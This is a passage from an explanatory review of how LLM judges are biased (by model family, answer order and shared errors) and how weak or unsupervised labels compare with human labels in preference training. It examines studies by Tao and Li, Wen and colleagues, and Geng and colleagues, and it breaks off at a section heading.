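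The average column lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Part of this lift comes from the other judges favouring their own families, which lowers their support for other families. If all four judges are equally partial, each gives its own family about 5 points more than a neutral judge would.

To check whether quality could still explain the same-family effect, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs. In the 248 of these that had usable verdicts from all four judges, the effect was 0.370 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%. It was 0.382 after adjustment for the human choice, so quality as people saw it explained none of the effect. This check depends on the annotators' verdicts, and they agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs.

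Familiarity with the text may explain more of the same-family effect. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and on average the judges gave tokens from their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Adding this measure to the statistical model cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable, since something else about the answers, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, could make them both more predictable and more appealing.

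The lift was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced it from 6.7 to 3.7. The study covers only four open model families and no tasks with checkable answers.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

Answer order was a larger problem for the judges than family preference. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

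Ordinary indecision can't produce a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a real preference but acts on it only with probability *p* each time. The chance that it names different winners in the two orders is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is at most 50%, when *p* is one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q* changes its winner with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

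For Gemma's rate of 78.8%, *q* would be about 0.88. Across all four judges, the first answer won 77.8% of the time. A study that always showed the student's answer first could therefore find that the student won by a wide margin over an equally good rival.

Awuni and colleagues counted a changed verdict as half a win for each side, which cancels out pure position bias but also removes any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family lift was 21.1 points. This isn't a better estimate of the true lift, because those pairs are a selected set and rely more on the Qwen judge. But it does suggest that a judge with strong position bias can look fairer to other families than it is.

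### Commercial judges measured against people

The four families in *Who Judges Matters* don't include GPT or Claude, the commercial models that papers on weak teachers usually use as judges. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, including their own. Three trained human raters also scored each answer for qualities such as completeness and correctness.

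The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score. It accounts for how strict each judge is compared with people and how strongly its scores respond to quality. Two further terms measure the extra credit a judge gives to its own answers and to those of other models in its family.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges from both families favoured answers from related models. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Li and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues also found less bias in Llama judges than in most others, so Llama's relative fairness is more believable than it would be from any one of these results alone.

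The extra credit was small, around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bias could determine which ranked first.

Errors in the human scores could exaggerate these figures. If raters miss some of the quality in the best answers, a judge that scores it correctly will seem too generous. This could affect the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models. It explains family preference less well, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra credit to the much weaker Claude 2. Controlling for answer length hardly changed the estimates.

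### Whether models have good reason to prefer themselves

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

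On MATH-500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. The figure was between 81% and 89% for the largest models on the other two tasks. So most of their self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

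Even that may not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking whether the judge still judges wrongly.

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of being better than the right one, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 19.3 points counts as self-preference, and it was measured on just 50 questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the rate for other models' wrong answers removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. Many judges then showed no self-preference, but the larger Qwen models often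 still clearly preferred their own answers.

The control also helps explain a result in Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used the majority verdict of three outside models as a stand-in for true quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than those models did, while the gap for the 14B version was only 2.1 points. A judge that guesses will give itself a win rate of about 50% however poor its answers are. In Roytburg and colleagues' test on similar prompts, the 0.5B model chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was the worse one, and it chose other models' worse answers just as often, so it was probably judging badly rather than favoring its own answers.

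Better controls don't always remove the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This is the same column comparison, applied to single models instead of families. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the preference, so it seems to come from the text of the answers.

By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections the largest raw advantage, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. The judges differed considerably, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

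Together, these studies cast doubt on a large, general self-preference, but they don't rule out a smaller one in particular judges. They are also only indirect evidence about leakage, where the judge compares two students' answers and wrote neither of them.

### Judges and students that make the same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough, because unrelated models can still think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

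$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

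Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, where the right answers were known, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

The pattern extended beyond model families. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors were more like its own, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Some of this must come from shared errors rather than favouritism, because a judge that has a fact wrong will mark the same mistake as correct, but the verdict is equally misleading either way.

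Similarity also affects how much a student can learn. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, and judged the students against known labels. On average, the students rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2% but below the ceiling of 86.3%.

Students gained more on tasks where their errors had differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of that came from differences in accuracy, because a student can learn more from a much more accurate teacher and also agrees with it less. Adjusting for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35.

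Goel and colleagues conclude that a weak teacher passes on knowledge the student lacks and also brings out knowledge it already has. Their evidence is that the students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Some of those correct answers could be luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely miss exactly the same questions. Training a second ceiling model from a different random starting point would show how many to expect without the teacher's help.

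Ideally, therefore, the teacher's mistakes differ from the student's, and the judge's mistakes differ from those of both. Such judges may be getting harder to find, because among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges on a panel can therefore share errors too.

### What this means for a win of a few points

Whether a judge related to the teacher helps the student depends on what the student is compared with. The judge is most likely to help a student trained on the teacher's answers against its own starting model or a copy of that model trained on human labels, because only the student has picked up the teacher's habits. When the student is compared with the teacher, the bias probably works against the student, since the teacher has those habits in full.

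A judge's preference for its own model family, where there is no training link, matters less when the student and its rival are copies of the same model. If both are Llama models, a judge that favours Llama models will favour both, and most of the effect cancels out. The preference matters more when the student and teacher come from different families and the judge is related to only one of them.

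Suppose a student trained on a weak teacher's answers beats a copy of the same model trained on human answers on 54% of prompts. If the judge belongs to the same series as the teacher, a boost of about 4 points, as in the table, would account for the student's entire lead over 50%. If the judge is the teacher itself, even a 59% win rate could reflect no real advantage. If the teacher only labelled pairs for DPO, the boost on AlpacaEval 2 would be closer to 1 point, and most of the lead would remain.

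By this standard, the meta-rewarding results described earlier look fairly safe from leakage. During the training loop, the student learned from its own answers and verdicts, not from answers by the judge, GPT-4. If the judge favoured AlpacaEval's reference answers, which come from GPT-4 Turbo, the student's win rate would be lower both before and after training, so this bias is unlikely to have created the gain.

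Close rankings are less reliable. In the AlpacaEval 2 top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined in May 2026, the typical gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, and only one of the nine gaps was larger than their family lift of 6.7 points. The gaps and the lift measure different things, but a bias even a quarter the size of the lift could reorder many of the neighbours.

The bias varies too much to be removed by subtracting a standard correction. Among the judges and students that Li and colleagues tested, average leakage scores ranged from −3.5% to 35.4%. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't help either. On pairs that people had already judged, their measure of bias was 18.3 with this instruction and 17.8 without it. Estimating the judge's bias from similar comparisons with known human verdicts, and adjusting for it, reduced the figure to 7.3.

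## A small model's labels against human labels

The teacher in Tao and Li's experiment was OPT-125M, the smallest model in an open series from Meta. It only picked the better of two answers, so leakage is a minor concern. Students trained on its labels scored at least as well on reward models as students trained on crowd workers' labels.

### How the small model labels a pair

The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. After dropping long examples, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs and split them in half.

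1. OPT-125M learns from the human labels on the first half, by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and then by DPO.
2. It labels the second half without seeing the human labels.
3. A larger student learns from the second half in the same two stages, using the small model's labels.
4. Another copy of the student does the same with the human labels.

Each label depends on how much DPO changed the small model. The score of reply *y* to prompt *x* is

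$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the two probabilities are the small model's own, before and after DPO, and β is a constant. If DPO doubled the probability of reply A and halved that of reply B, the label goes to A, even if B is still the more probable text.

The small model learned what a good reply is from 50,000 human labels, so its own labels indirectly reflect the human labelers' opinions. As in Burns and colleagues' experiments, those human labels could have trained the student directly, so an even split saves little human labeling. Training the small model on a smaller share saves more. When OPT-125M learned from a sixteenth of the pairs, about 6,250, its student scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for a student trained on human labels for the other 93,750. Tao and Li don't report a score for a student trained directly on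 the 6,250.

### Three reward models as judges

A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favour whichever comes first, and it needs little enough compute to run on all of the roughly 11,000 test prompts. But its scores have no natural unit, and they reflect the preference data it learned from. A student trained to maximize a reward model's score can learn to exploit its errors, though none of these students was trained to maximize its judge's score.

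The main judge was a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on the Unified-Feedback collection. Tao and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Each cell gives the average score with the small model's labels, then with human labels.

| Student | Main judge | RM-Mistral-7B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 / 4.63 | 9.63 / 8.67 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 / 5.39 | 10.38 / 9.68 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
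| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 / 6.19 | 11.01 / 10.42 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 / 6.69 | 11.24 / 10.65 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

Students trained on the small model's labels are ahead in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the DeBERTa judge reverses the result for the smallest student. The size of the lead also depends on the judge. For the same pair of OPT-1.3B students, the average lead is 0.21 under one Mistral judge and 0.96 under the other. If both judges score on the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.21 on a prompt means a 55% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.96 means a 72% chance.

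The judges aren't independent of one another or of the experiment. Two of them started from the same Mistral model. The model card for RM-Mistral-7B on Hugging Face lists the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF among its training data. The card for the DeBERTa judge, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), also lists HH-RLHF, along with the summarization data that Tao and Li used for a second set of tests. The small model's students also won all four comparisons in those tests, which the DeBERTa model judged.

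The judge learned from the crowd, so it might favour the student trained on the crowd's labels. It could also favour the student trained on the small model's labels, because the small model learned from the same crowd and may reproduce the preferences the workers shared, such as one for long replies, without their individual mistakes. Tao and Li don't report how long the students' answers were, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

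### Five more splits of the data

With 11,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds little error to the average scores. Training is a larger source of chance, because a different split changes which pairs teach the small model and which teach the students. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B comparison on five more random splits. The average score was 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is

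$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12}{5} + \frac{0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

The difference of 0.14 is therefore about 0.6 standard errors. If the published variances are actually standard deviations, a mix-up that sometimes happens, the difference would be 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold for significance. Both figures treat the two students' results on each split as independent. If the students tend to do well on the same splits, the true standard error is smaller, but the paper gives only averages and variances, which aren't enough to check this.

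It is fairer to say that the small model's labels match human labels than that they exceed them, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to +0.7. Those differences are small compared with the gain from training on either set of labels, which raised the untrained model's score by at least 2.4 points. A large advantage for the human labels is therefore unlikely on this judge's scale.

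The same variation weakens the paper's ranking of teachers. OPT-1.3B students scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with GPT-4, which was prompted and not trained on the human labels. Scores for the same teacher typically differed by about 0.35 from one split to another, so the 0.32 gap between single runs with OPT-125M and GPT-4 isn't enough to establish Tao and Li's conclusion that a small specialized model can teach better than GPT-4. GPT-Neo-125M, which is the same size as OPT-125M, produced a student that scored 4.55, slightly below the 4.63 for human labels.

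GPT-4 also judged five of the student models, and the win rates, as mentioned earlier, were near 50%. GPT-4 was instructed to consider "level of detail", which could reward longer answers, but it still found no clear advantage for the small model's students. Their small win under the reward model is therefore a tie under GPT-4.

### When the small model and the crowd disagreed

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Labels that disagree with the human labels this often should produce a clearly worse student, unless the human labels are also poor or the disagreements hardly matter.

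Tao and Li argue that the human labels are poor. When the small model and the human labelers chose different replies, the main judge scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 46%. Tao and Li take this as a sign that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment. But if the two replies were equally good, even labels chosen at random would beat the human labels in about half of such disagreements. Both judges favored the human choice more often than the small model's, and the main judge scored the human choice 0.36 points higher on average.

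Another test suggests that many of the disagreements were over pairs that were hard to judge. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 the same question ten times for each pair and measured the share of verdicts that went to its more frequent choice. The share averaged 0.84 when the small model and the crowd agreed, and 0.66 when they didn't. Ten coin tosses would average 0.62, so GPT-4's verdicts on the disputed pairs were only slightly more consistent than chance.

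This largely explains the tie between the students. On the 39.4% of pairs where the labels differed, the main judge agreed with the crowd 55.7% of the time and with the small model 44.3%. Across all pairs, the crowd's labels therefore matched the judge's only about 4.5 percentage points more often than the small model's did. Two students trained on such similarly accurate labels should perform similarly.

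The judge's scores for the training pairs also make it less likely that the small model's labels were better. On average, the replies the crowd chose scored 1.52 points more than the ones it rejected, compared with 1.23 points for the small model's choices. The judge thus rated the crowd's labels higher. It rated the student trained on them slightly lower, but chance in training is enough to explain that difference.

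### Learning from labels that contradict people

In a more surprising experiment, the student trained only on the disputed pairs, so every training label was the opposite of the human one. It scored 4.01, 1.79 points above the untrained model. Tao and Li take this as evidence that the small model's labels are useful even when they contradict the human ones.

The low starting point explains part of the gain. The untrained OPT-1.3B could only continue text, and its answers averaged about 2.2. The replies the small model chose in the disputed pairs averaged 5.17, even though people had rejected them. The student began by imitating those replies, and imitating almost any competent assistant would have improved its answers.

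A control experiment shows that imitation is only part of the explanation. Tao and Li took a random 39.4% of the pairs, reversed the human labels and trained a student on those alone. It scored 1.53, which is 0.69 points below the untrained model. One reply was obviously better in many of the random pairs, so reversing their labels taught the student to favour bad answers. In the disputed pairs, the two replies were similar in quality, and the wrong label did less harm.

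| Training labels | Share agreeing with the crowd | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| All of the small model's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that agree with the crowd | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradict the crowd | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human labels with a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | 1.53 |

The first and fourth rows are the best evidence for the small model. Both label sets agree with the crowd equally often, but the small model's student scored 0.93 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to an unlucky split. It matters where the errors fall, because a teacher that errs mainly on close calls can be far more useful than its agreement rate suggests. This also helps reconcile the result with the low PGR that Burns and colleagues found on reward modelling, where a mistake on a close call counted as much as one on an obvious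 call.

The paper's argument that human labels are noisy rests partly on examples. In one, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One reply listed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other asked whether the user meant nutrients. The crowd worker chose the question, while the small model chose the list. The judge gave the list 6.82 and the question 3.25, and most readers would probably prefer the list too.

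Another example shows why the judge's scores can't establish whether a worker made a mistake. A user asked why weight affects tolerance to alcohol. The small model chose a reply saying that heavier people may have a lower tolerance, which is generally backwards. The worker chose a shorter reply saying that the body stores alcohol as fat, which is also wrong. The judge gave the first reply 8.05 and the second 6.66, so the longer and more cautious of two false answers got the higher score. Other people are a better check on a worker's label than a reward model is.

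### A model that labels its own examples

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) included that kind of check. (This paper came before the study of Claude agents by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.) In one of its tests, the correct label for a pair of answers was the majority verdict of four people, while each human training label came from one person.

The paper also does away with the weak teacher. In its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels the training examples itself, looking for the set of labels that makes most sense as a whole:

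1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. Repair any contradictions, such as labelling two solutions to a problem as correct when their answers differ.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. Sometimes keep it even if it doesn't, but less and less often as the search goes on.

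The overall score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much weight this gets relative to contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which coherence guards against overfitting. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description, given what the model learned in pretraining. By this account, the method depends on the model having already learned the right concept in pretraining.

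Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on these labels and compared them with copies trained on other labels. The figures are percent accuracy.

| Task | What decides the correct label | Known or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | Answer key, plus a model's check of the steps | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | The benchmark's labels | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
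| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | Majority of four people | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | What the authors reported | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The Alpaca row comes closest to Tao and Li's claim, and it uses human judgments as the standard. A model trained on its own labels agreed with the human majority 2.5 points more often than one trained on single human labels. With 933 test questions, that lead could be partly due to chance, but it fits the argument that one person's label is a noisy guide to what people generally prefer.

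Labels with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors gave clearly worse results, as in Tao and Li's control. The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned connected "better poem" with "sun".

### An assistant judged by a relative's reward model

The most ambitious claim concerns a chat assistant trained without human preference labels. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 examples from the data Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku and set aside the human labels. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 of the examples using ICM. The researchers trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to label the remaining examples, and trained a final reward model on the full set. They then used the final reward model to train the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku by reinforcement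 learning. They trained a second copy for equally long with a reward model trained on the human labels.

The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the one trained on human labels. The judge was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it came from the same developer and model generation as both students. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic's blog, opens with the claim that the assistant "outperforms a similarly trained human-supervised baseline", without naming the judge at that point.

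Using a separate reward model as the judge was better than using either student's own, because each student was trained to score well on its own. Any general bias toward Claude models should also mostly cancel out, since both students started as the same model. But one student learned from a Claude model's judgments of what is "helpful, harmless, and honest", and the judge, another Claude model's production reward model, may favor similar answers. The judge was probably also trained on human preferences much like those used to train the other student, which would favor that student instead. The paper doesn't describe the judge's training data, so neither effect can be measured.

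In a second test, RewardBench, a reward model must pick the better of two replies, and the correct choice is known. The reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0%, and the human-supervised one scored 72.2%. This supports the claim that the labels were good, without relying on Anthropic's judge. But a better reward model doesn't guarantee that the assistant trained with it writes better answers.

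The human-supervised rival was also far from the best model Anthropic could build with human labels. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had trained much longer on more data, won 92% of its comparisons with it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 0.4 points and a 92% win rate is a lead of about 2.4, so leaving out the human labels produced roughly a sixth of the improvement that full production training did, by this judge's scores.

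### What later checks found

Outsiders can't rerun the Claude experiment without Anthropic's models and data, but they can check the Llama experiments. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods did almost as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of correct labels. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the model what the task was.

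When the researchers also fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removed contradictions between rounds, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. These results support the finding that a pretrained model can work without many human labels, but they also suggest that matching a few thousand labels is easy.

More human labels changed the result. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples for each task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on the benchmark labels gained about 10 points. Their unsupervised methods improved less, mostly not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM itself at that size. The RewardBench result came from a much larger dataset, so the advantage of human labels may depend on how difficult and varied the examples are.

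Some of the original scores also have problems. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA is probably too high, because the rule against contradictions leaked the answers. It required replies to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels matched. Suppose four replies each name a different city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital, and the rule requires all four to share a label. They can't all be true, so the model can infer that all four are false without knowing the right city.

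The original prompts also ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly when the prompts had no examples and more when they had randomly labelled ones, so the starting scores had been too low. Shrivastava and colleagues then ran the official ICM code on Alpaca, with settings that its authors confirmed. The labels reached about 75% accuracy but fell to about 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256, and someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop it.

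Labels can be coherent and still wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models harder tasks, in which something other than the truth stood out. They tested several methods that use a model's internal activations, along with the simpler method of feeding predictions back as examples, which produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. Given a prompt to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable across all the tests.

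*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes two failures that bear on chat assistants. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the method that feeds predictions back ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Unsupervised methods also did badly at spotting malicious computer commands, even with balanced data, partly because they picked up on features such as answer length. An assistant's reward model could make the same mistake if length or a confident tone stood out more than helpfulness.

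## An 8-billion-parameter model trained on answers from smaller models

Geng and colleagues tested their student on ten benchmarks with checkable answers and on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as the judge. Because both kinds of judge scored the same trained model, comparing the results shows how much of the improvement depends on the model judge.

The starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, is an intermediate stage of Tülu 3, an open chat assistant. To finish Tülu 3, its developers collected answers from 22 models, some of them far larger, and had GPT-4o score the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts, but took all the preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and all the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without checking which answer in a pair was better. When they later had GPT-4o judge the pairs, its choices matched these labels 80.5%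 of the time.

### Why a difference can teach when imitation hurts

Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, compare three ways of training the starting model on answers from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Before this training, the starting model solved 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, the 3B model solved 75.7% and the 1B model solved 44.4%. Training the starting model to imitate the 3B model lowered its score to 70.3%, and training it to imitate the 1B model lowered its score to 46.4%. Training it with DPO to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5%, higher than all three original scores.

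A student trained to imitate an answer also learns its mistakes. Preference tuning mainly teaches the student how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one, so it does little to teach a mistake that both answers contain.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and answers yes or no. The argument is geometric:

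1. Picture each classifier's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. The perfect classifier is an arrow too. In the paper's set-up, a classifier's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the perfect one, divided by 180 degrees.
2. Learning to prefer the better teacher's labels moves the student's arrow towards that teacher and away from the weaker one. On average, it moves in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's.
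3. The better teacher's arrow points more towards the perfect one, so the subtraction leaves a step in the right direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student.
4. The subtraction also leaves some of the teachers' errors, which push the student sideways. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost always nearly at right angles to the student's own, so they rarely make those worse.

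A short enough move in this direction improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

Here α is the cosine of the angle to the perfect arrow for the better teacher (*c*), the weaker teacher (*r*) and the student (0). *N* measures how closely the teachers' leftover errors line up with the student's. If the teachers' errors are exactly at right angles to the student's, *N* is zero and any gap between the teachers is enough.

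In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student, but the improvement may be tiny. If all three sets of errors are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, and further training eventually lowers it towards 57%. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of them cancel out in the subtraction, and accuracy can reach about 87%. Two models from the same family probably share many errors, which may partly explain why the gains in real language models are larger than the right-angle calculation suggests.

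The researchers also checked whether the direction of the preference matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3B model, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the drop after the reversal suggests that the gain came from the difference between the models rather than from preference tuning in general.

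### Three headings preferred to two

Preference tuning can exaggerate style in the same way. Geng and colleagues generated answers with an exact number of bold section headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with two | 2.9 |
| Prefer three to two | 81.1 |
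| Prefer two to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three to another with three | 6.1 |

The student learned that more headings were better, but nothing in the data showed where that stopped being true. It ended up bolding almost every word, although no training answer had more than three headings.

The Qwen answers could have a milder version of this effect. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when humans first settled the world. The 3B model's preferred answer is a numbered list with bold labels, and the 1.5B model's rejected answer is a plain paragraph. The preferred answer also has more detail, so the student could learn to give fuller answers, to format them more heavily, or both. The tests described earlier found that many model judges favour formatting, but AlpacaEval 2 corrects only for length.

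### The gain with and without the model judge

The table gives the scores for the main experiment.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Teacher (Qwen 2.5 3B) | Student before | Student after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | +23.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | +11.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | +10.9 |
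| GSM8K | School mathematics | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | +7.4 |
| IFEval | Obeying exact instructions | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | +7.3 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | +2.1 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming, with stricter tests | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | +1.9 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | +0.8 |
| BigBenchHard | General reasoning | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | +0.2 |
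| HumanEval | Programming | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | −1.8 |

The average gain is 6.1 points with AlpacaEval 2 and 4.35 without it, so this one test accounts for over a third of the total improvement across the eleven tests. The student still clearly improved on its starting model, since its scores rose on nine of the ten tests with checkable answers. The exception was HumanEval, where the drop amounts to about three of 164 problems.

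Scores near 50% change more easily than scores near 0% or 100%. In log-odds, which adjust for this, the AlpacaEval 2 gain is still almost three times the MATH gain.

The paper's most practical claim is that this cheap data works as well as the original Tülu 3 data. Averaging the gains separately for the two kinds of judge gives:

| Preference data | Gain, all eleven tests | Gain, AlpacaEval 2 | Gain, ten checkable tests |
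|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B preferred to 1.5B | 6.1 | 23.9 | 4.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 5.8 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 5.7 | 17.7 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3B preferred to 1B | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The first three sets of data are practically tied on the checkable tests, so the claim to match Tülu 3 still holds under a different judge. The small lead in the overall average does not hold, because nearly all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2. The results were similar with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. On average, the Qwen pairs led that model's original preference data by 0.2 points across all eleven tests and trailed it by 0.1 across the ten checkable ones.

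Differences this small mean little. The main student was the best of five training runs with different seeds, which makes its score slightly too high. The Tülu 3 developers also chose the best of several seeds, so the comparison between the top two rows is reasonably fair. The models in the two lower rows weren't selected this way.

### Where the student overtook its teacher
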